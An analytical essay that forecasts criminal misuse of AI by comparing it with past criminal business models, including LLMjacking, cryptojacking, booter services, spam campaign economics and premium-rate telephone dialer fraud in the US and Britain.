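# Forecasting AI misuse from the history of criminal business models

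## Online crime as a business, and forecasting from past cases

Cybercrime is crime in which digital technology plays a significant part, and much of it is a business. Computer fraud is older than the internet. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, mentions a savings bank that lost more than $1 million in the early 1970s to a fraud directed by its own head teller. An industry grew up around the turn of the millennium, when online marketplaces for stolen data began to attract hundreds and sometimes thousands of members. For *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus drew on almost 250 interviews with police, security professionals and former offenders in 20 countries. He describes coders, managers and street criminals who keep accounts, market their products and recruit from the same pool of talent as technology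 companies.

Online criminals have repeatedly adapted old ways of making money to new technologies. Here, a scheme is a repeatable way of making money from an offence, and a lineage is a series of schemes that make money in the same basic way using successive technologies. If lineages develop with some regularity, their history should help predict how criminals will use artificial intelligence (AI).

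Two cases five years apart illustrate the resemblance. In the first, in 2021, Charles O. Parks III opened accounts under various names with two cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. He told one of them that he was building a training company for 10,000 students, but no such company existed, and he left the bills unpaid. He used more than $3.5 million worth of computing to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, which means running the calculations for which a currency's network pays out new coins. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, published by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes the case. It appeared in August 2025, when a judge sentenced him to a year and a day. Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. Many cryptojackers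 break in, but Parks got access by lying to the computers' owners.

The later case concerns large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Companies that build on these models pay for what they use, so anyone who steals a company's access can run the models at its expense. This theft is called LLMjacking and is the subject of Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access. Some thieves use the stolen access themselves and others resell it. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one reseller that charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use while leaving a victim with almost $1 million of model costs. In several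 of the incidents, the victim had never switched on the AI services it was billed for.

Mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers and reselling stolen access to AI models both earn criminals money while the victim pays for the computing. A miner can sell coins to anyone on an open market, but a reseller has to find customers who want cheap AI and will trust a criminal to supply it.

### The four steps of a scheme

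Someone running a criminal scheme must reach victims, take something of value, turn it into money, and avoid interruption long enough to make a profit. Parks reached his victims by signing up as a customer, and he took computing time from them. He turned the computing time into cryptocurrency, which he converted to dollars through cryptocurrency exchanges, a marketplace for digital collectibles, an online payment provider and ordinary bank accounts. Meanwhile, he deflected his victims' questions about his usage and unpaid balances.

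Security researchers use "monetization" to mean making money from stolen value. It includes choosing a method and the last step, cash-out, in which the criminal converts what he took into money he can spend. The payment channel is the route that money travels. For example, the security company Sysdig found a marketplace that resold hijacked model access and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

One theft can support many kinds of income, so it helps to consider how criminals steal something separately from how they make money from it. Thomas and colleagues list what a criminal can extract from a single hijacked computer. Its internet connection can send junk email, its processor can mine coins, its storage can host web pages for another scam, and its owner will sooner or later type in a password or card number. A criminal who already knows how to get in can therefore switch to a better-paying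 use when one appears. LLMjacking looks like an example. The attackers were stealing cloud credentials before there were language models worth reselling, and what is new is mostly how they make money from the credentials.

The four steps resemble a list in *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018), which breaks eight criminal business models, including extortion, click fraud, card theft and cryptocurrency mining, into the resources each needs. The paper finds four in common: development, distribution, take-over and cash-out. Its list starts with writing software and leaves out staying in business. For forecasting, steps a scheme can do without matter less than steps that can end it. Some confidence frauds need no software of their own, while every scheme risks being shut down by a bank, a company or a police force.

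Cash-out tends to be the hardest of the four. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews measurement studies which found that the means of attack, such as accounts, web traffic and hosting, are cheap and plentiful, while ways of collecting the money are scarce, subject to identity checks and slow to expand. The best-known of these studies followed junk email from the message to the sale. The vast majority of purchases cleared through a handful of banks, and sellers could replace a web address far more easily than a bank. So a technology that makes victims cheaper to reach will not by itself make a scheme much larger if the proceeds still have to pass through the same few payment channels.

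### Old crimes and new machines

Criminologists often divide cybercrime into cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime. Cyber-dependent crime, such as spreading malicious software or flooding a website with traffic, cannot happen without computers. Cyber-enabled crime is a conventional offence, usually fraud, that computers make easier. LLMjacking would be cyber-dependent, while using a cloned voice to beg a grandparent for bail money would be cyber-enabled.

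Lusthaus calls the division "illusory". He argues that legislators who outlaw unauthorized access are targeting a technique, which criminals nearly always use to commit a familiar offence. They use malicious software to steal from bank accounts, and they break into databases for card numbers to use in fraud. He sees a spectrum from crimes that involve little technology to crimes that involve a great deal.

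Criminologists have disagreed about whether past crime is a useful guide to online crime. Peter Grabosky held that virtual crime is basically familiar crime committed through a new medium. David Wall answered that the internet has features too novel for the comparison. If Wall is right, we can learn little about AI misuse from the history of phone fraud. Grabosky's view has gained ground in the field, and Lusthaus, in *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?*, agrees that the tools have changed while theft, fraud and extortion remain. But Grabosky allowed that the efficiency of the new methods might be unprecedented, so history could be a fair guide to the kinds of crime people will commit with AI and a poor one to the amount.

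### Buying the steps from other criminals

Few offenders carry out all four steps themselves. Cybercrime-as-a-service is the sale of criminal tools, access or labour to other criminals as a packaged service. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2018) gives the example of a spammer, who once had to send the email, acquire the address lists, build the shop, register its web address, take the payments, deliver the goods and answer the complaints, but can now hire a specialist for each task. Lusthaus regards this as ordinary division of labour, with criminal versions of the usual business safeguards: customer ratings, third parties who hold the payment until the goods are verified, and senior members who rule on disputes. Muncaster reports that Google found the same split in LLMjacking, with some groups breaking in and others handling the resale.

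These services lower the cost of entry, and they can make money without being very good. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) cites a service that disguised malicious phone apps and was not especially good at it, but still earned between $5,100 and $61,160 in six months. The same paper cites an eleven-year study of one forum, where supply and demand for criminal services held steady even after police took down major marketplaces.

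It is less certain how much of their work criminals outsource. Van Wegberg and colleagues examined about 44,000 listings and more than 564,000 transactions on eight anonymous marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. Criminals could buy something for most parts of a scheme, but many products sold in small volumes. Trade between criminals on these marketplaces totaled a little over $8 million across the period, including about $2 million in 2016. Cash-out services had the most listings and the highest revenue, as one would expect if cashing out is the scarce step. These figures are a minimum, since commission schemes and subscriptions often trade elsewhere. Even so, it would be a mistake to assume that anyone can buy a complete criminal business ready-made.

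### The outside view

The idea behind the forecasting method comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. People planning a project normally take the inside view, estimating its duration and cost from its particular details. These estimates tend to be too optimistic. The outside view starts with how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. A reference class is a set of past cases, judged similar to the current one, whose outcomes are used to forecast it. The base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that set.

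Builders had reason to want better forecasts, because demand for new rail lines typically falls well short of what was predicted, by 51% according to Collins's *The outside view*. Planners have since used Flyvbjerg's database to adjust the cost estimates for London's Crossrail and the Edinburgh tram. In its simplest form, Collins notes, the method uses the average outcome of past projects as the forecast.

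In a hypothetical example, an analyst wants to know whether a new AI scheme will earn criminals steady money within three years of its first known case. She studies the tools, reads the criminals' own discussions and estimates a 90% chance. Then she lists ten earlier schemes of the same sort and finds that six earned steady money within three years. That base rate gives her an outside-view forecast of 60%.

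A forecaster might list ten past criminal schemes, six of them successful, and estimate a 60% chance that a new scheme will succeed. She then removes two of the successes because they relied on a payment channel that no longer exists, which leaves four in eight, or 50%. A colleague remembers five more schemes that criminals tried and soon dropped, and including those lowers the rate to four in thirteen, about 31%. The forecast has fallen by about half, although nothing about the new scheme has changed.

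The worst problem in applying the method to crime is probably that failures are forgotten. Thomas and colleagues observe that underground entrepreneurs constantly try new ideas, most of which fail, and that others copy the few that make real money. Researchers and police also pay more attention to the successes. A reference class built from published histories will therefore contain too many successes, making its base rate of success too high.

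Past construction projects are also easier to study than past crimes because their budgets and opening dates are published. Banks and phone companies also learn from the last fraud and change their defences, so the conditions that produced an old base rate may be gone by the time anyone uses it. The method has limits even in construction. strategy+business' *Looking Outside A Fresh Approach to Project Management* quotes a warning that a suitable class is harder to find for "new and unfamiliar technologies", which AI is, and Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues write in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and where it applies. The American Planning Association recommended using it in addition to traditional methods. That seems the right approach for crime too, with forecasters starting from the base rate and then moving away from it for reasons they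 can state.

### Order, timing and scale

"Can history predict AI misuse?" is really three questions, and they need different evidence.

A forecaster can predict the order in which AI misuse schemes will appear without predicting their dates. This involves asking which of the four steps criminals can already perform and which one AI makes cheaper. A scheme that needs only one new step should appear before one that also needs a new payment channel.

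Forecasting the timing of a scheme means estimating the lag, the time the scheme takes to reach routine profitable use. Forecasters can measure the lag from when the technology becomes available or from the first known case. These dates may be years apart, so a forecast that doesn't clearly specify its starting point is hard to prove wrong.

The scale of misuse can be measured by victims' losses or by criminals' income, and forecasts of the two could both be correct and differ many times over. Parks cost his victims more than $3.5 million and mined less than $1 million in cryptocurrency. The gap can be far wider in LLMjacking. At $60 a month, the reseller that Sugue describes would have needed about 16,000 monthly payments to collect what its victim owed. Lusthaus notes that some estimates put the annual cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that security companies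 may gain from exaggerating the threat. Adding up all criminal sales would count some money twice. Thomas and colleagues distinguish profit centres, which bring in money from victims, from support centres, which sell to other criminals and so are paid with money that profit centres have already taken.

All of this applies to crime for profit. Lusthaus limits his study to such crime and excludes attacks motivated by revenge, sexual interest, recreation, ideology or the interests of a state. Someone who uses AI to humiliate a former partner does not need to make money from it, and so is not held back by the scarcity of payment channels, which limits many frauds, or by falling prices when too many competitors enter. Such misuse may come earlier or spread further than the history of billing fraud and extortion would suggest, and a base rate drawn from profitable schemes is weak evidence about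 it either way.

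## What lets a criminal scheme start, grow and stop

Most criminal schemes fail, so a forecaster needs to explain why a few grow. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats online criminals as entrepreneurs and follows a scheme through six stages. The scheme needs certain preconditions, has to get past barriers to entry, and then has to find a pathway to scale. Bottlenecks slow its growth, weak defenders let it continue, and saturation eventually limits it.

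Unlike a legitimate startup, a criminal gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, the researchers point out on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. It has to pay for new products out of its own profits, like a technology company run with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". Such a business would probably favour ideas that are cheap to try and make money quickly.

### Attacks for hire, stage by stage

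A booter is a paid service that floods a website or a gamer's internet connection with traffic until it fails. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters and on archived posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Its findings illustrate each of the six stages.

A scheme's preconditions are the things that must exist before anyone can attempt it. Booters needed badly configured machines on the internet that their operators could use to generate traffic. They also needed customers, and found them in online gaming, where a minority of players had long enjoyed spoiling other people's games. Services such as PayPal let the operators collect small payments from strangers.

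Barriers to entry keep out people who would like to commit the crime but can't. Someone who wanted to knock a website offline once needed either a crowd of volunteers, as the activist movement Anonymous had, or a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Now they need only the money to hire a booter, a service that carries out such attacks for customers. Running a booter still takes some skill, but Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A “sophisticated attack”?* that one capable person can lower the barrier for everyone else by packaging a tool or publishing its code.

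A scheme stays small if it depends on one person's effort. Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, grew by renting out spare capacity, often to each other. One provider said in an interview that 70% of his attack power came from other sites. Newcomers could resell an established service instead of maintaining their own, and the established service earned more from the same machines. The trade therefore concentrated around a few operators.

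The main bottleneck for booters was the dull work of maintaining them. Servers crashed, hosting companies closed accounts, and customers complained. Few competent people wanted to do this work, and most of those who did lacked the skill to automate it. Collier and colleagues found that many eventually quit out of boredom, and one former provider lost all motivation in under a year. A booter could lose its reputation quickly once the person maintaining it left. This labour shortage has little to do with hacking, and an AI agent that could keep servers running would relieve it.

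Defenders are weak when the people who could stop a scheme lack the means or a good reason to do so. Booter customers generally assume, correctly in most cases, that the police won't pursue such petty offences. The owner of a badly configured machine is seldom the person under attack, so he gains little by fixing it. Payment and hosting companies closed booters' accounts, but the operators opened new ones, so the closures made the business more tedious to run without ending it.

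A scheme reaches saturation when competition, or a shortage of victims or resources, stops it growing. Booter customers who suffered too much downtime moved to a rival, and the work could earn only limited money and respect. An operator can remove a bottleneck by hiring or automating, but extra capacity won't increase the number of gamers who hold grudges and want to buy attacks.

Anderson and colleagues developed the framework through case studies, and claim only that it "may help predict" how well new kinds of cybercrime will do. A forecaster can use it to decide which obstacles to look for, but she needs figures from an actual campaign to learn how much difference removing one would make.

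### What a campaign earns

The profit from a scheme that approaches many people is roughly:

**profit = people approached × conversion rate × payment × share kept after cash-out − costs**

The conversion rate is the share of people approached who end up paying. The first four terms multiply, so doubling any one doubles income, and if any one is close to zero, the others hardly help. Costs are then subtracted. Cutting them can never save more than the criminal was spending, but it may make approaching many more people worthwhile.

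*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often junk email leads to an attempted purchase. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email on its owners' orders. They ran eight computers that relayed those orders, and changed the links in some messages to lead to a harmless copy of the pharmacy Storm was advertising. Over 26 days, the hijacked computers tried to send 347.6 million of these altered emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something, which is one for every 12.4 million emails attempted.

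The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, an average of just under $100. Because the copied shop stopped working at checkout, the researchers couldn't tell whether the buyers would have completed their purchases. Spammers who advertised for such pharmacies typically kept 40% to 50% of each sale, so they would have earned at most $1,366 from these orders. Criminals who sold spam delivery charged a little under $80 per million emails. At $80, the campaign would have cost about $27,800 and lost more than $26,000. To break even, the campaign would have needed delivery at about a twentieth of that price.

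Storm kept sending the emails anyway. Kanich and colleagues suspect that its owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay for delivery. The owners' main expense would then have been labour, which the researchers guess was two or three good programmers. They estimate that they saw about 1.5% of the network and that the whole network would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year, of which the owners might have kept $1.75 million. They warn against extrapolating from so few sales and against assuming the same conversion rate for other campaigns.

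Suppose AI had made the emails more persuasive. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12% of recipients clicked on links in generic scam emails, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for emails that AI wrote and sent by itself. In the Storm campaign, only about one visitor in 376 tried to buy, but a generous estimate would assume that sales also rose 4.5-fold.

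*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one personalized email with AI at $0.002 to $0.004. The table applies these figures to the Storm campaign, assuming that the spammer keeps half of each sale and also pays for delivery.

| Change to the campaign | Sales | Spammer keeps | Costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | $1,366 | $27,807 | −$26,441 |
| 4.5 times as many buyers | 126 | $6,147 | $27,807 | −$21,660 |
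| 4.5 times as many buyers, with AI writing every email at $0.002 | 126 | $6,147 | $722,988 | −$716,841 |
| Delivery 25 times cheaper | 28 | $1,366 | $1,112 | $254 |
| Delivery 25 times cheaper and 4.5 times as many buyers | 126 | $6,147 | $1,112 | $5,035 |

More persuasive emails don't make the campaign profitable while delivery costs $80 per million. Paying $0.002 for AI to write each one makes the loss far larger, because that is 25 times the cost of delivering it. About one recipient in 23,000 would then have to buy for the spammer to break even, more than 500 times the measured rate. Models are getting cheaper, and at a hundredth of that price, writing an email would cost less than delivering it.

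Saving labour wouldn't have changed the Storm spam botnet much, since its software already filled in the emails from templates. If its owners kept $1.75 million a year and paid three programmers $100,000 each out of it, their profit before other expenses was $1.45 million. Replacing all three with free AI would have raised that profit by about a fifth.

The effect is much larger when a person has to write each message. Suppose a fraudster pays someone $10 per target to research them and write a convincing email. One target in 100 pays $500, and he keeps half. A thousand emails would bring him $2,500 but cost $10,000, so he doesn't send them. If AI can write equally good emails for $0.004 each, a thousand cost $4, and he makes almost $2,500. The crime becomes profitable even though victims are no more gullible and pay no more than before.

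The fraudster would like to send a million emails. At the same rates, 10,000 people would pay him $5 million. But if his bank accounts can take in only $100,000 a month before the banks close them, he reaches that limit with 200 victims, or 20,000 emails, and the other 980,000 emails earn him nothing that month. Spammers faced a similar constraint because only a few banks cleared their sales, as Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues found in *Click Trajectories*. The fraudster's conversion rate may also fall once rivals send similar emails and people learn to distrust them.

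### Closed revenue or new tools

Criminals may not adopt a new method even when the arithmetic shows it would pay. *Beyond the Hype* (2026) is a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They argue that criminals innovate when an existing source of income dries up, and seldom because a new technology has appeared. Most groups stick with whatever works, since there are more poorly protected victims than they can handle.

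Lyne and MacColl's best evidence is the Cl0p extortion group, which exploited a flaw in the file-transfer software MOVEit and took data from over a thousand victims at once. The group then showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims. If it was struggling, an AI that found more flaws would only have added to its backlog. Lyne and MacColl also note that modern ransomware, which locks or steals data for payment, relied on techniques that had been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. Criminals mostly changed how they chose victims, divided the work and collected payment.

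The history of Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, also seems to fit. Criminals sold it for several thousand dollars a copy until its source code leaked and the market for the program disappeared. Collier and colleagues describe how the people around it then began charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it. The loss of one source of income led directly to a new business model. But the leak also made the tool free, and the new service opened it to people with little skill, so the episode can support the opposite theory.

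That theory holds that a large enough fall in the cost of skill or labour creates new crime by itself. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to language models. A human attacker looks for a rare flaw in a product with millions of users, because a product with a few thousand isn't worth his time. A model can look for easy flaws in thousands of small products and tailor an attack to each victim. The paper demonstrates that such attacks were becoming practical, though some were still too expensive to use widely. Britain's National Crime Agency has similarly warned, in a statement carried by Computer Weekly, that AI services "lower barriers to entry, increasing the number of cyber criminals".

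Booters are probably the best historical evidence for this view. The gamers who bought attacks had lacked the skill to attack anyone themselves, and a mass market appeared when a cheap service removed that obstacle. They were not professional criminals who had lost their old income. Collier and Clayton say that the release of the code for Mirai, a program for building botnets, also sharply lowered the skill required.

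By early 2026, AI had not clearly made cybercrime easier for novices to enter. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of online criminal communities, found patchy adoption and relatively little change in the skill novices needed, perhaps partly because they could already get ready-made scripts. There are signs of change among more capable offenders, though. SC Media UK quotes an account of an extortionist who used Anthropic's Claude to scout for targets, help steal passwords, sort the victims and draft ransom notes. One person with such a tool may be able to do work that once needed several.

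Lyne and MacColl's list of what made ransomware profitable includes cryptocurrency, which gave extortionists a cheap and reliable way to collect. This is a difficulty for their argument, because cryptocurrency was a new technology that created an opportunity without any old source of income having to close first. Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that a technology has little effect on a scheme unless it eases whatever was limiting that scheme. Better ways of breaking in would not do that for extortion groups that already have more victims than they can handle.

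A better way of reading stolen files might let extortion groups get more money from each victim, even without attacking anyone new. Lyne and MacColl explain that these groups collect enormous quantities of data but lack the staff, knowledge and sometimes the English to search it for anything valuable. They expect AI to be useful first in this search, helping criminals press victims for payment and resell old data. SC Media UK reports that the Dragonforce ransomware group has already advertised a service of this kind.

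### Why routine attacks get called sophisticated

Much of the evidence about new criminal methods comes from people with a reason to make those methods sound impressive. Collier and Clayton observe that people describe almost every cybercrime as a "sophisticated attack", and argue that most are routine. One of their examples is a 17-year-old in England who copied the website of a gift-voucher company, bought search advertisements to put his copy above the original, and took £6,000 in a week. Police later found that his 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. Both the police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, although copying a website is fairly easy and businesses buy search advertisements every day.

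In 2015, teenagers used an old technique to steal customers' details from the British internet provider TalkTalk. The company told its customers that the criminals were "very smart" and their attacks increasingly sophisticated, but the regulator fined it £400,000 for failing to take the most basic precautions.

A company that lost its customers' data wants them to believe nobody could have prevented it, particularly if they might sue. Its IT department can use the same story to ask for a larger budget. Police can use it to explain why they failed to catch anyone, or to take more credit when they succeed. Security vendors sell products against advanced threats, and their researchers build careers on unusual attacks, since ordinary ones make poor publicity. The criminals enjoy the reputation for skill. Collier and Clayton don't think all of these people are cynical, because many of them know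 too little about ordinary cybercrime to recognize it.

Their case rests on examples and long experience of the field, and they don't count how many attacks were routine. They accept that some are sophisticated, including the SolarWinds intrusion, which gave its attackers undetected access to many thousands of corporate and government websites. But their examples are a good reason to distrust descriptions of attacks as a measure of how much crime has changed. Victims and vendors have just as much reason to call an attack "AI-powered" as to call it "sophisticated". A forecaster who counted such announcements would overestimate how much of the crime was new, and might credit AI with frauds that would have worked without it.

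### Telling the two explanations apart

The number of ransomware groups can rise without new criminals entering the trade. According to DLA Piper, the security firm S-RM responded to attacks by 67 groups in its latest annual count, up from 58 the year before. Such a rise would be expected if AI were letting new people in, but Lyne and MacColl note that many groups have broken up in the past couple of years, which also produces more names. The figure covers only the cases that S-RM handled, and it doesn't distinguish new criminals from old ones who have left their gangs.

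It would be more informative to know who adopts a new tool and how their other income was doing at the time. If Lyne and MacColl are right, most adopters will be established criminals whose earnings have recently fallen. If easier access to skills is enough to start a scheme, people with no criminal record will start making money while older schemes still pay well, and they will target victims who were previously too small to be worth the effort. Either way, the evidence has to be income, because criminals try many tools that never earn them anything.

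A natural experiment could show more clearly whether criminals adopt new tools because they have lost income or simply because the tools are available. Suppose an AI tool becomes available everywhere in the same month, and banks in one country then block the payments that a common fraud depends on. If lost income drives innovation, criminals who target that country should adopt the tool widely, while those who target its neighbours mostly keep their existing methods. If availability is enough, use of the tool should spread in all of these countries at about the same time, starting before the banks act.

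## Telephone billing fraud, from modem dialers to text-message charges

In 2004, British regulators tried to stop telephone billing fraud by restricting one range of expensive phone numbers. They left a cheaper range alone, so the policy came close to being an experiment. In this kind of fraud, a criminal causes calls or texts that someone else must pay for and collects a share of the charge. He needs no card number or bank password because the phone company sends the bill, collects the money and passes part of it along.

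### How a call pays a third party

Premium-rate numbers let people pay for things like television votes, chat lines and ringtones through their phone bills. In Britain in the mid-2000s, these calls usually cost between 10p and £1.50 a minute. According to *Notification of approval of an emergency code amendment* (2005), from the communications regulator Ofcom, the caller's phone company kept a small fee, the company that connected the call to the service took another share, and most of the price went to the business behind the number.

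An ordinary international call can also earn money for a third party. The phone company that receives the call is entitled to part of the charge, according to RFE/RL's *Moldova* (1997). A foreign company with high rates and few callers can therefore profit by sharing its part with anyone who brings it more calls.

American sellers of recorded information turned to these arrangements in the 1990s. A federal rule required them to state their prices on domestic premium numbers, which begin with 900, but it didn't cover international numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued one seller who had advertised a free sweepstakes. According to the FTC, callers reached a 15-minute recording at up to $2.33 a minute, of which the seller received 37 cents. A caller who listened to the end paid more than $30, and the seller received $5.55. The move abroad fits Lyne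 and MacColl's argument that criminals innovate when an old source of income closes.

### Moldova, 1996–97

A dialer is software that makes a victim's modem call an expensive phone number, with the criminal receiving a share of the revenue. Most home computers in the 1990s connected to the internet through a modem that dialed a local number, so a program could raise the victim's phone bill by changing that number.

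In late December 1996, AT&T noticed a spike in calls to Moldova, all to the same number, and alerted federal officials. By mid-February, the FTC had a court order against the operators. According to the FTC's complaint, adult websites promised free pictures to anyone who installed a "viewer". The program cut the visitor's connection, silenced the modem and reconnected through a Moldovan number at more than $2 a minute. The call continued after the visitor left the site, until he switched off the computer. The calls went only as far as Canada, but customers paid the Moldovan rate.

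In February, the FTC reported thousands of consumers and hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges. When it announced settlements in November, it counted more than 38,000 consumers and $2.74 million in refunds. That is about $72 each, or roughly half an hour at just over $2 a minute. Part of the increase came from additional operators that investigators had found in the meantime, but an estimate of the scheme's size based on the first announcement would have been far too low.

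AT&T at first expected customers to pay, since it had to pay its foreign counterpart. Money moved slowly through this channel, which helped the authorities. The head of the FTC's consumer bureau said in remarks the agency published that the operators had not yet received some of their proceeds when the court froze their assets.

One of the five commissioners, Christine Varney, voted against bringing the case. She agreed that the technology could cause "tremendous consumer injury", but thought that measures other than lawsuits would do more to stop it spreading to other sites.

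### Madagascar, 2000

Three months after the Moldova order, Automatic Communications signed a contract with Madagascar's national phone company for the right to carry calls to certain Madagascar numbers, collect the charges, and deliver the calls wherever it liked. The Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Verity International, Ltd* (2006) describes the business that followed. Adult websites offered a dialer as a way to pay, and AT&T carried the calls to London and billed them as calls to Madagascar. The money passed from AT&T to its British affiliate, to Automatic Communications, to a marketing company and to the websites, with each keeping some.

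These sites were more open about the charge than the Moldova ones, because visitors clicked through screens that explained it. But nobody checked whether the visitor was the person who paid the phone bill, who might be a parent or an employer.

Websites began using the system in January 2000. Over about seven months, AT&T billed $29 million for calls to these numbers, about thirty times as much per month as in the previous twelve months, when it billed $1.6 million. Refunds rose from 8% of billings to 38%. AT&T ended the contract in July.

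Sprint agreed to carry the calls but not to bill for them, so Automatic Communications had bills sent under the name of a related firm, Verity. Datamation reports that they averaged $127. If that average holds for all 91,683 bills the court counted, customers owed about $11.6 million but paid only $1.6 million, or about 14%. When the same kind of charge had appeared on AT&T's own bills, with a warning that customers who didn't pay could lose their phone service, about 62% of the billed amount remained after refunds. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the FTC sued within weeks of the Verity bills and cut collection short. Still, it suggests that the scheme depended heavily on a phone company's willingness to put the charge on its bill.

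Sprint stopped carrying the calls in September 2000, and the billing system never returned. The appeals court upheld the finding that the operators had broken the law but threw out the lower court's order to pay $17.9 million.

### Britain, 2004–05

Dialers became a widespread problem in Britain. ICSTIS, the industry-funded body that supervised premium-rate services, received about 60,000 complaints between August 2003 and July 2004, two-thirds of them about dialers, according to Ofcom's *Conditions regulating Premium Rate Services* (2006). In April and May 2004, more than 5,000 people a day called its helpline. Some had knowingly used a dialer that then failed to uninstall itself, while others had only tried to close a pop-up window.

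The operators could usually collect before their victims knew anything was wrong. Phone companies competed for premium-rate business by paying operators once or twice a week, and Ofcom found that some operators received their share as much as three months before the victim's bill arrived. A dishonest operator could disappear by then, leaving nothing to pay a fine with.

From August 6, 2004, networks needed ICSTIS's permission to supply a premium number for a dialer. Permitted dialers had to show the price, get the user's consent, display a running clock or total, and hang up once the charge reached £20. ICSTIS barred 11 unlicensed companies in a single week that autumn, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and required dialer companies' revenue to be held back. It also worked with the phone company BT to take down 1,000 suspect numbers in three months, according to MarkJ (2004). In August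 2005, Ofcom approved a rule requiring networks to hold all premium-rate revenue for at least 30 days.

Premium-rate complaints of all kinds fell 66% in 2005 to almost 27,000, according to Pinsent Masons' *Premium rate call complaints falling* (2006). ICSTIS claimed that complaints and enquiries about dialers alone had fallen 99% by autumn 2005. The claim appears in an article from the technology news site The Register, which eircomtribunal copied to an Irish forum in *Ofcom* (2005). The article attributes much of the fall to broadband, and ICSTIS had a reason to credit itself.

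Dialers rarely worked on broadband users, who didn't dial a number to get online. But the shift to broadband was too slow to explain most of the decline in complaints. Dial-up made up just over 69% of British internet subscriptions in July 2004, according to Out-Law, and 35.8% in December 2005, according to The Media Leader's *Broadband Accounts For 64% Of UK Internet Connections*. Since total subscriptions grew slightly, the number of dial-up connections fell by about 45%. If complaints had fallen in proportion, ICSTIS would still have received more than half as many at the end of 2005 as at the peak.

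The spread of broadband explains the early months of 2005 even less well. Dialer complaints averaged about 3,300 a month in the year to July 2004. Ofcom's chart for 2005 shows no month above 1,800, although it covers only numbers beginning with 09, the main premium range. Complaints had fallen by at least 45% by January, while dial-up connections had fallen by only about 15%, judging from the December share in *2005 UK Internet Connectivity Statistics* (MarkJ, 2006).

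Broadband may have mattered somewhat more than these figures suggest, because the heaviest internet users, who were most exposed to dialers, probably switched first. But a consumer advocate quoted in The Independent's *Wake-up call on premium-rate telephone scams* expected the worst harm to fall on older and less technical people, who were staying with dial-up.

The general 30-day hold came too late to have caused most of the fall. Holding back dialer revenue earlier may have helped, but ICSTIS introduced that measure at nearly the same time as licensing, so their effects can't be separated in the complaint figures. Number blocking was less essential. *CAB Issues Rogue Dialler Warning* (MarkJ, 2005) reported that legal action forced BT to end its voluntary blocking of numbers in February 2005. Dialer complaints still stayed well below their 2004 level.

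The best evidence that licensing worked comes from comparing the phone numbers it covered with those it didn't. ICSTIS had no authority over cheaper numbers beginning with 08, which cost at most 10p a minute. During 2005, complaints to Ofcom about dialers on these numbers rose while complaints about those on 09 numbers fell. Broadband alone should have reduced both. Ofcom suspected that operators were switching to 08 numbers to escape the permission rule, as American sellers had moved abroad to escape the rule on 900 numbers.

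Dialer operators moved to 0871 numbers, which were less lucrative because they charged 10p a minute rather than £1.50. Ofcom's *Conditions regulating Premium Rate Services* (2005) reports that BT examined 95 complaints about dialers on these numbers and found an average charge of £161. Running up that charge takes almost 27 hours of connection at 10p a minute, compared with under two hours at £1.50. BT was receiving about 158 complaints and enquiries a week about 0871 numbers, a tiny fraction of the calls that had overwhelmed ICSTIS the year before. One phone company's count isn't directly comparable with the regulator's, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the fraud stopped rather than moved.

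Complaints about 08 dialers had also subsided by the time Ofcom extended the rules to them in mid-2006. Ofcom observed that premium-rate scams tend to come in waves. BT withheld suspicious payments more than 70 times in 2005, compared with 48 times in the previous two years combined.

The Independent's *Regulator set to target premium rate scams* quoted a security consultant who predicted that tighter British controls wouldn't solve the problem, because dialers could call overseas numbers just as easily. ICSTIS told phone networks that no legitimate dialer used international numbers and advised them to cut off any that did. The prediction was wrong about dialers, but other kinds of billing fraud succeeded using international numbers.

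### Texts and international numbers

After modems, mobile phones gave criminals another way to run up charges, by text message. Complaints about text services were already common in Britain before smartphones. During most of 2005, ICSTIS received 7,628 complaints about the short numbers used for premium texts, compared with 10,934 about 09 numbers. Later, malicious apps, including some for Android phones, sent premium texts without the owner's knowledge, as dialers had done with calls. Sahin and Francillon list mobile malware and phone scams among the ways criminals abuse premium numbers.

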